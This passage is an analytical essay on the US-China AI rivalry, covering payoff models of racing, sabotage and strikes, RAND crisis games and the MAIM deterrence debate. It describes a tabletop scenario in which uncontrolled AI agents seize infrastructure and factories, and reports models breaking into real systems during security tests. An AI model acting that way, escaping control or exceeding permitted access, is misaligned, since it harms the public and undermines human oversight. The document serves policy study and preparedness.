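Root next adds preemptive strikes, which make the rivalry less stable again. When the worst threat was sabotage, a country could ignore a rival's progress. Now it has to consider whether the rival might destroy its AI project, and whether to attack first. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite an argument that a state that is behind would probably feel justified in attacking, because without a treaty protecting its autonomy it could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. They also suggest that China might hold back because it thought its own chances of winning were good enough.

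Whether a strike benefits the attacker depends on what follows it. Root's abstract attributes instability to the possibility of strikes and does not mention retaliation. Abraham and colleagues' model does not include attacks, and a country can respond to a rival that speeds up only by speeding up too. War appears only as part of c, along with runaway AI and new weapons of mass destruction. It harms both countries equally and does not depend on anyone deciding to fight. The model therefore cannot show when a state that is losing the race would use force.

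Retaliation is easy to add to the sabotage example. Suppose a rival is about to get the wonder weapon, and the other country would lose 100 if it succeeded. A strike has a 50 per cent chance of preventing this and costs 10 to carry out. Without retaliation, the expected gain from striking is 50 − 10, or 40, so the country should attack. Now suppose the strike might provoke a nuclear war, in which the attacker would lose 1,000.

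expected gain from striking = 40 − (chance of nuclear retaliation × 1,000)

A 4 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation cancels the gain, and at 10 per cent the attacker would lose 60 on average. If the strike were less likely to succeed, an even smaller risk of retaliation would rule it out. The threat of sufficiently damaging retaliation therefore reverses the result on strikes, as long as leaders believe the retaliation might come.

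The risk of nuclear war may not reverse the result on sabotage. In the game without a wonder weapon, a country gains 20 by betraying a cooperative rival, so deterring it would take a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war. Almost nobody expects a government to start a nuclear war over corrupted training data. Two countries could refrain from bombing each other's data centres for fear of nuclear war but continue to sabotage them quietly, which is close to what Mueller expects.

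*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for a different kind of attack, a nuclear first strike meant to destroy the enemy's arsenal:

smallest prize worth a first strike = (cost of the attempt + chance of failure × loss from nuclear war) ÷ chance of success

With the same cost of 10, an even chance of success and a loss of 1,000, the prize would have to be worth at least 1,020. For a prize of only 100, the strike would need about a 92 per cent chance of success. The formula assumes that a successful strike leaves the victim unable to retaliate. That assumption would be badly wrong for an attack on an AI project, because a country that lost its best data centre would still have all its missiles.

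The paper contrasts this nuclear standoff with the race to AGI, which it treats as having no credible second strike. It assumes that whoever gets a loyal AGI first will dominate the loser in every field, so waiting does not protect a country. Fearon's argument contradicts that assumption, because if the loser's submarines survive, it can still retaliate and the logic of the nuclear standoff still applies. The two games therefore differ only if AGI gives the winner a disarming strike or near-perfect defence, and Fearon thinks it probably cannot provide either.

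A country may still have reason to strike first even if its enemy can retaliate. Suppose it would lose 1,000 if its enemy attacked first but only 900 if it attacked first, because it would destroy some of the enemy's missiles. It should strike only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If AGI made a first strike more effective and cut the loss to 500, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent. Peace and war are then both equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects. Fearon worries about this reciprocal fear.

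### Danger that both countries share

Finally, Root adds a growing danger to both countries from misuse, misalignment or the spread of AGI to others. He finds that this danger could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

In the wonder weapon example, betraying a cooperative rival gains a country 70, so it would stop wanting to do so if another round of sabotage added more than 70 in harm to itself. If the harm added by sabotage rises by 10 each round, this happens in the eighth round. The country weighs only the harm it can still avoid, because cooperating now cannot undo the danger of earlier rounds. At that point the game becomes one of coordination, as Abraham and colleagues' does when c is large, and each country still has to believe that the other will cooperate.

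Nonproliferation is a likely subject for such cooperation because neither country can gain by letting terrorists have AGI. But the incentive to cooperate arises only after the danger has become serious, and a catastrophe could come first. Shared danger can also give a state a reason to attack if it thinks a careless rival is about to lose control of its AI and will not listen to warnings. Katzke and Futerman conclude, more hopefully, that the risk of war between great powers makes mutual restraint best for every state involved.

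### Where the payoffs come from

A government cannot use any of these formulas to work out what AGI is worth. Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral", and it is, in the sense that advocates of racing and advocates of restraint can both use it and reach opposite conclusions by choosing different values for A, B and c. Abraham and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but the model uses the difference in value between coming first and coming second, which could be small even if the worldwide total is enormous.

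That difference depends on whether an early lead lasts, which is the question behind RAND's idea of a decisive economic advantage. If followers soon catch up, B is close to A and there is little reason to hurry. If the leader keeps pulling ahead, B might be close to zero. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is always positive, so the loser still gains something from AGI. A government that expects to lose its independence would assign B a large negative value. In the earlier example, the gain from accelerating rises from 12 to 60 when B falls from 40 to −200, so a danger that reduces the payoff by 20 no longer deters anyone from accelerating.

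Coming second could also be better than coming first, because a follower can copy what worked and avoid the leader's mistakes. Abraham and colleagues list this among the possibilities that would change the game. If B were larger than A, neither country would want to accelerate, even if doing so were perfectly safe. Chinese leaders might see the race this way if they thought their country was better at using AGI than inventing it.

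The two governments may also disagree about the payoffs. Suppose that American leaders put the harm from the danger at 5, Chinese leaders put it at 20, and each side knows the other's estimate. The United States accelerates whatever China does. China would prefer that both held back, but once it expects the United States to accelerate, its payoff is 50 if it accelerates too and 38 if it holds back. One government that plays down the danger is enough to start a race, so persuading only the more cautious government of the danger would not prevent one.

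In Predd and colleagues' exercises, belief in a first-mover advantage went with aggressive advice. A formal model can take that belief as given and work out its consequences, but it cannot show whether the belief is true.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information, which leaves out one of the main explanations of war. Fearon argued in 1995 that war can result from commitment problems and from states' private information about their own strength and resolve, which they have a reason to misrepresent. Delaney applies this theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, and thinks both causes, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war. Unless both countries have the same information, one that is behind may exaggerate its progress to deter an attack, while one that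 is ahead may hide its progress to avoid provoking one.

### Countries made of companies

Abraham and colleagues treat each country as one player and assume that its government guides its companies' choices. This simplification is imperfect for both countries and fits the United States badly, because several private laboratories there compete with each other as well as with China.

Companies may have stronger reasons to hurry than their governments. Suppose an American company would gain the same 12 by accelerating, and the danger would do the country 20 in harm, of which the company would bear only 2. The company would accelerate because its gain exceeds its share of the harm. The United States and China could then be in a coordination game, with both governments ready to hold back, while their companies remained in a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from Washington would mean little to Beijing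 unless Washington could make American companies keep it.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game that separates some of these interests by assigning teams different roles in the AI race. Its developers found that technology firms in the game usually ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. A government misled this way could sincerely believe its country was being careful, while a rival whose spies had learned otherwise would conclude that the government was lying.

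Governments in the game that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the front-runner from deploying radically transformative AI, and the developers said this concern had grown over time. These attacks show that players can find force attractive even when no payoff table makes it the best move. But the players did not face the real consequences of war, so the game is weak evidence of how often real leaders would take the same risk.

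RAND has also studied instability with a simulation, Breakwater, which *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* described in April 2026. Such simulations can supplement the formal models by following a rivalry through many interacting decisions, which would be very hard to represent in a table with two choices for each side. But they have the same difficulty with payoffs. Someone has to decide how much a simulated government fears losing the race and how much it fears nuclear war, and in the invented examples above, a change of a few percentage points in the expected chance of retaliation can turn an attack from a good choice into a disastrous one.

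## What players advised in RAND's simulated AGI crises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" games, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council, in an acute crisis involving AI. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the players recommend a response to the president. The players bring their own fears of a rival's AGI and of war, whereas a formal model has to assume how much leaders fear each.

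RAND runs the games on its Infinite Potential platform. Soon after the first report on the games came out in October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven wrote that it had run 52 sessions over the previous year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the number of sessions has since reached the hundreds.

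The researchers simulated crises because they expect the US government to deal with AGI mainly by reacting to one incident after another, rather than by making policy in advance. They want to find out what officials would wish they had prepared.

### Who plays, and how

RAND devised the "Day After" format in the 1990s for exercises on nuclear proliferation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. Players need no preparation. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like today's. They question the expert, discuss what the government should aim for, and consider courses of action drafted by their fictional staffs. A second briefing then describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. After another discussion, the facilitator asks the players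 what they now think of their earlier advice. Some groups finish by discussing what the government could have done beforehand.

Players represent the interests of their assigned department but do not have to imitate anyone who has run it. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts later search the notes for the judgements the advice depended on and for the capabilities and ready-made plans that players wanted.

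Fifty people took part in the four sessions that Smith and colleagues report:

| Players | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts, from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth session, with 11 current or former officials, had members much like those of a real committee. In the third, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. An idea that such different groups support is probably not peculiar to one profession. But a statement about "all exercises" gives the junior analysts' session as much weight as the officials'.

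RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or might have to, then added people who had shown an interest in the subject and others its AI experts recommended. Some were not technical specialists, but a real Principals Committee would probably include more people who had never thought about AGI. Those people might be slower to believe in it or more easily frightened by it.

### Two Moonshots

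RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. The Apollo programme cost more in today's money, but it took over a decade. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company says amounts to AGI.

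Players therefore had to judge the technical claims that China could succeed within a year and that the American company already had, without being able to check either. Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what each meant by AGI. Someone who takes the term to mean a very capable office assistant can expect years to respond, while someone who has in mind a machine that improves itself may expect only weeks.

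Players often favoured helping American companies with investment and looser energy regulations. They also saw ways to give the laboratories proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Sharing such data would make the laboratories a more valuable target for Chinese spies, whom Mueller expects to be active in any case.

Players disagreed about how to deal with China. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some American advantage for an entente with China.

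Players most lacked a way to tell quickly whether AGI really brings a durable first-mover advantage. They wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to have an agreed way of working with the companies that build it. A better-informed government could check the company's claim sooner, but testing a model shows only what it can do now, not how long its owner's lead will last. Officials might get an excellent technical assessment and still disagree about China for the same reasons as before.

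In their summary of the sessions, Predd and colleagues refer to "actions to counter China's AI progress", which could cover anything from export controls to bombing. They do not name sabotage, strikes or nuclear signals, but the warning about strategic and crisis stability suggests that some of the options were more serious than export controls. They write that players would seek an understanding with China, but do not say how players expected China to respond to that or to anything else.

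China's response matters most in the second turn, because the two countries may have switched positions. If the company is right, the United States has AGI and China does not. Chinese leaders would then face the questions the American players had just struggled with, and would know less about the system than Washington did. If they also believed that the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage, the American players' reasoning would lead them towards aggressive measures against the American project. According to Burdette and Demelash, the United States might also consider attacking at this point, to keep its monopoly. Players cannot play out these possibilities in a game where everyone is on the American side.

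### Robot Insurgency

War came up more directly in the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack takes over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and the US government cannot determine who is responsible. A week later in the story, players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

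Players' first-turn advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively enough to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped control, the United States and China would need to work together at once to lock down networks and stop it spreading. Players recognised that these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to cooperate closely on securing computer networks.

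But the players had to give their first advice a week before they learned the truth. A real government that guessed China was responsible would have spent that week preparing to fight China, then found that it needed China's help. Smith and colleagues do not report which culprit each group thought most likely, or whether any group wanted to act against China immediately.

Players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would incline them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Mueller thinks uncertainty about AGI could either encourage or discourage preventive action, and here it encouraged it. But these players had already suffered an attack that killed people, unlike a state that is merely losing a race to develop AGI.

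China would presumably have been a victim too, since the attacks were worldwide, and the United States would probably have been one of its main suspects. The players wanted to prevent aggression, but if American forces had moved towards Taiwan, Chinese leaders might have taken the move for the second stage of an American attack and concluded that a war had begun.

Players' one expectation of China was that it or another state might exploit the crisis. They asked for "flexible deterrence options" to discourage this. Pentagon planners use a very similar term for prepared steps short of war, such as sending an aircraft carrier to a region or imposing sanctions. Smith and colleagues do not list the options players had in mind, and they record no discussion of nuclear threats.

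Every group wanted to strike back at the rogue AI but did not know how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which burn out electronics. Small devices can do this at short range, but doing it across a whole region would mean exploding a nuclear weapon high above it. Smith and colleagues do not specify which kind players meant. Using either kind against agents running on servers in China or Russia would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, which could easily see a nuclear pulse as an attempt to blind its forces before a larger strike.

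All four groups thought they would need China's cooperation against the escaped AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis, so that both sides would be used to discussing the danger. One group said the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary contact unreliable. In that case, Chinese officials might doubt that an urgent message from Washington was genuine, and a channel improvised during the crisis might be useless. About a year after these sessions, Trump and Xi told their officials to set up a channel for talks on AI, though talks between diplomats are very different from a secure line that would work during a cyberattack.

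Players also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be infected. These measures are attractive partly because they threaten no one. They would also give a government something useful to do while it waited for better evidence, making a hasty accusation less tempting.

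### A virus and an economic crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 players. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' advice depended partly on the thresholds for escalation and deterrence, meaning what an opponent would have to do before the United States retaliated and how severe the retaliation would be.

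That threshold is hard to set for an engineered virus. An accidental release does not deserve the same response as an attack, but the two may look alike for weeks, and the virus itself does not show who released it. Threats of punishment are therefore a poor defence. Players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against a virus of any origin. They also wanted closer monitoring of who was acquiring biological weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence.

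The largest set of results, and the one least related to war, comes from *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, in which players from government, business and civil society faced severe economic disruption. Nearly every group warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job. Such job losses bear on international conflict mainly through one of the six routes to war that Burdette and his co-authors considered and thought unlikely, in which leaders facing upheaval at home look for an enemy abroad.

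### How far to trust the results

Girven says the aim of the games is preparedness, not prediction, and they serve that aim well. Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, liked to point out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Bringing together a dozen people with different experience is a simple way to reduce this problem. A planner working alone might well have asked for a hotline to Beijing, but it is less clear that they would have noticed that the escaped AI might control the telephone network. Such a discovery is useful even if the scenario is very unlikely, because the gap it exposes exists anyway.

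The link between belief in a first-mover advantage and aggressive advice is also believable, partly because it makes sense. But players already held their beliefs when they arrived, and those who expect AGI to be decisive may also be more hawkish about China in general. RAND could test the link by telling half the groups that experts expect the lead to last and the other half that experts expect it to vanish within months. Smith and colleagues plan a similar test for attribution. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, players may be able to trace the attack quickly, which would show whether better evidence makes them more cautious.

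The designers also influence what players talk about. Players discuss options their fictional staffs have prepared. In the Robot Insurgency storyline, the government was already considering military options against any state that seemed to be involved, so it is not surprising that players discussed war with China. Between sessions, the researchers slightly adjusted the scenario and the options to sharpen the discussion.

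Extreme choices are especially hard to judge from a small number of groups. Suppose one group in ten would recommend a nuclear threat. The chance that none of four groups would do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, and for six groups it is still 53 per cent. RAND would need to run the same scenario 29 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. The absence of nuclear threats from Smith and colleagues' report is therefore very weak evidence that real officials would rule them out.

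Players also risk nothing when they recommend mobilising against China in a two-hour game. This doesn't necessarily make them reckless. When Schelling ran games about Berlin in September 1961, with one team playing the United States and another the Soviet Union, the organisers were struck by how hard it was to get the teams to fight. Real leaders have more to lose, but they are also tired, under political pressure and sometimes misinformed, and a calm afternoon's discussion doesn't reproduce those conditions.

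Sean Lawson, a critic of alarm about cyberattacks, objects instead to the AI companies' own disaster exercises. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that they repeat old assumptions that catastrophe is inevitable, that the public will panic and that Washington will act only after the disaster. News reports then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat.

Lawson's warning partly applies to RAND's games. Their designers expect crises to produce policy, and two of the Robot Insurgency groups worried about panic. But those groups also debated whether civilians could help, so they did not see the public as merely helpless. Some players were ready to let people destroy dangerous machines, while others feared vigilantes. RAND's researchers also call AGI hypothetical and do not claim that a robot insurgency is coming. The warning is most useful to readers who might treat the game's 26 fictional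 deaths in Los Angeles as evidence of a real threat.

The most serious gap in the Robot Insurgency game is that nobody plays China, so China does only what the players imagine. An independent opponent does things that planners have not thought of. In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, a retired Marine general commanding the enemy side sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, and sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack.

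RAND could partly fill this gap by adding a second table of Chinese scholars or former officials, who would hear the same news as the Americans and be free to respond. If the American players sent ships towards Taiwan, they would learn within the hour how the Chinese players interpreted the move, though not what Xi Jinping would do. The format already works outside the United States. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three such exercises, in which senior German, Dutch and French officials acted as their countries' cabinets in an AI-enabled cyber crisis.

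## The case against threatening attacks on rival AI projects

Players in RAND's games had to improvise a response to a rival close to AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang urged governments to choose their response in advance and tell each other what it would be. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. They used "superintelligence" much as Fearon does, to mean AI far beyond human abilities, and called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Three RAND researchers published a critical reply the same month.

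### What MAIM threatens

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage a threatening rival project before it succeeds, because they think a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. In their view, a government that expected sabotage would not dare to seek a monopoly on superintelligence. They compare this deterrence with mutual assured destruction (MAD) during the Cold War, when a superpower that launched a nuclear attack could expect to be destroyed in return.

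The attacks would come in stages. A state would first spy on the project. It might then spoil training runs covertly, through hackers or disloyal employees, and move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. If those failed, it could attack the data centre physically, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to explain the stages to one another beforehand, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

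MAIM's main attraction is that it might bring some order to things governments would do anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence services and cyber commands need little reason to spy on a rival's AI laboratories and prepare attacks on its data centres. A government that came to fear superintelligence would have those attacks ready, and without some earlier understanding it would have to guess what its rival would tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja want warnings, talks and inspections to replace the guessing. They add that wary governments won't readily accept inspections without a strong reason, and that each side's ability to sabotage the other could supply one.

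"Superintelligence Strategy" also answers the objection that American and Chinese AI are only months apart. It warns of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no human help. If a country could do ten years of research in one, a six-month lead would be worth five years at the old pace.

### Damage without nuclear weapons

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr restated their objections in early 2026 in his essay on the path to superintelligence. One is that the targets number in the hundreds, too many for either country to hit without nuclear weapons. If he is right, a rival could reasonably expect that a government whose sabotage failed would give up rather than risk nuclear war.

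According to Hendrycks and Khoja, AI projects are more fragile than this suggests. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs for the race.

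Their answer works for quiet sabotage, since an attacker needs only one way in to ruin a single training run. It works less well against a country determined to recover, because the developer would repair the damage, learn how the attacker got in and start again. The attacker would then have to keep succeeding or turn to something more destructive.

The more destructive options make nuclear weapons hard to avoid. In his review of the debate for IAPS, Oscar Delaney covers many of the same means as Mueller, but adds small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics. He thinks China is much less likely to use these than cyberattacks or deniable sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. He also notes that China apparently has no long-range missiles that the United States would know were non-nuclear,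 so American leaders might have half an hour to decide whether missiles heading for a data centre in Texas carried nuclear warheads. The United States could reach Chinese data centres with conventional bombs and cruise missiles, which makes its threat somewhat more credible, but it would still face the hundreds of targets Mazarr describes.

Delaney treats MAIM as a prediction and estimates how likely it is to be right, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If both conditions were met, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

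0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25 per cent

The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40) that China would do serious damage and the United States would not back down. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, but if they are right, MAIM would lead to a dangerous confrontation about two-thirds as often as it would lead to American restraint.

### Red lines

Before attacking, a government would need to know when a rival's project had become intolerable. Rehman and colleagues see no obvious threshold, and doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify a war. In nuclear deterrence, the threshold is a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, count that clarity among the reasons mutual assured destruction works.

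Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

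Vague threats can deter, but the power grid is an easier case than AI research. A foreign government can avoid causing a national blackout, and everyone would notice if it caused one. AI research can shift gradually from humans working with AI assistance to AI working under human supervision, and a company might cross the line without deciding to. Delaney points out that the United States could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack. The generals' warning creates another problem for MAIM, because a cyberattack on a data centre's electricity supply might also black out homes and hospitals. An attacker could then come close to the threshold for nuclear retaliation while still at a low stage of the escalation ladder.

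Poor intelligence makes this worse. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Even a good intelligence service could mislead its government. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of starting a recursion in any year. The service detects 90 per cent of recursions and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years it would give 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be false.

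Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They hope that data centre inspections and checks on where chips are will eventually give governments better evidence. Until the United States and China accept such measures, the RAND authors' objection holds for any attack serious enough to start a war.

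### Whether a determined rival would stop

Rehman and colleagues also question whether a credible threat of attack would deter anyone. A country that gives up its project is no better off than one that loses its project to a successful attack, so it may decide to continue and risk being attacked. Mazarr adds that if the country reaches superintelligence before the attack comes, it may be able to prevent it.

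In another example with invented numbers, superintelligence is worth 100 to a country, and trying to build it uses resources worth 10. If the country risks losing only the project, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works at least 90 per cent of the time. If the sabotage also starts a wider conflict that does the country harm equal to 40, whether or not the project survives, sabotage that works half the time is enough to deter it. Much of MAIM's deterrent effect may therefore come from the danger of a wider conflict, which is what its critics most want to avoid.

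Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a country that refused to stop. That country would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow the project down. Threats aimed specifically at recursion might push its companies towards safer methods. If the country ignored repeated warnings and refused to negotiate, other states would know how hostile its intentions were and could consider "sober next steps".

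The argument about delay is reasonable, and months of delay could be valuable if governments used them to negotiate. But Hendrycks and Khoja do not say what the next steps would be. If a country had already protected itself from sabotage and rejected talks, a rival government would have few options except a large attack. A country's refusal to be inspected is also weak evidence of hostile intentions, since frightened governments hide things too.

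### Escalation

The RAND researchers fear most that MAIM would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr argues that MAIM also reverses the lesson of the Cold War. The superpowers avoided nuclear war because neither could gain by striking first, but MAIM requires each side to stay ready to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD. They say they used MAD as a teaching device, and that MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM does not require a victim to survive an attack and retaliate, and it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. Several objections based on the comparison with MAD therefore fail. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so attacking it was far less dangerous than attacking China or the United States would be.

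Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat is self-defence, because the state trying to dominate everyone else is the one doing the coercing. They blame the danger of escalation on the AI race itself. They argue that frightened governments would attack anyway, and would attack earlier and more clumsily if nobody had discussed the rules.

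Whether that reply succeeds depends on how likely an attack would be without MAIM. If governments would attack anyway, agreed stages and regular talks could make the attacks smaller and less frequent. If they would probably hold back, as Burdette and Demelash expect, a doctrine that commits them to attacking adds a danger. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching and regard the competition as gradual, which supports the RAND authors' position for now.

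Two other situations are more worrying. The first involves a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and Mazarr's evidence about Chinese opinion is no reason to be reassured about Russian leaders. The second is the war over Taiwan that Mueller considered. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make such a war more likely, and Delaney observes that attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish once it had started.

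### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", rests on a different forecast, in which superintelligence emerges through many small steps and arrives in some fields long before others. Scientists would still need time to test even a brilliant AI's discoveries, and factories would need time to build its designs. Neither country would then face a single moment when the other was about to become all-powerful. Mazarr worries more about separate dangers accumulating, such as an engineered virus, a cyberattack on a power system or an AI that escapes control. He wrote that the first incidents might come within months. In the summer of 2026, models broke into real systems during security tests, which was a mild version of what he had in mind.

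Mazarr would begin by having the United States and China each formally commit not to attack the other's AI progress, a commitment Washington could make official doctrine. The two countries could then build confidence through other measures, including work on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. In their paper on cooperation, Chase and Marcellino also find incentives to reduce shared risks. Mazarr would also have the United States show restraint in using its new AI capabilities, so that other countries would not expect it to use them for conquest.

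Mazarr also wants the United States to improve its intelligence so that it knows as much as possible about foreign AI programmes, can spot signs that someone is misusing or losing control of an AI, and can tell who is behind an attack. He wants the country to keep investing in AI and its use throughout the economy, because a country that has not fallen far behind has less reason to do something desperate.

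The most important element of Mazarr's proposal is resilience. The United States would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society to keep functioning during cyberattacks and other disasters. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy starts from a similar idea. Mazarr would also preserve the ability to retaliate by many means, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

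This advice conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because the threat of sabotage works only if projects remain vulnerable. Delaney suggests that a government that prefers MAIM should even stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what it is doing. A government cannot fully follow both approaches, because a data centre that can survive a reckless Chinese attack could also survive one meant to stop reckless work by the Americans inside it.

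Promises of restraint face a commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" to mean a country's use of decisive AI superiority to undermine another's survival. Delaney doubts that the United States could say or do anything beforehand that would bind it once it had that much power. One possible safeguard he mentions is to build a rule into American AI systems that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the rule. He thinks Washington may be unwilling to accept such a tight constraint. Beijing would also need a way to verify that the rule was there and worked.

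Mazarr agrees that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His other measures also have drawbacks: the intelligence work needed to follow a laboratory's progress looks much like preparation for sabotage, and two countries that both insist on not falling behind are still racing. The plan works best if progress is as gradual as he expects. If one country did pull far ahead behind well-defended data centres, its rival would have few mild ways to slow it, and might have to either accept being behind or make a much more dangerous threat.

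### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

The two governments moved slightly closer to Mazarr's position in 2026. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, both sides announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

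Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit did not produce a formal AI agreement. The quoted passages on AI contain no promise to leave the other country's AI projects alone, and no threat to attack them. The leaders also seemed to view the danger of AI differently. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

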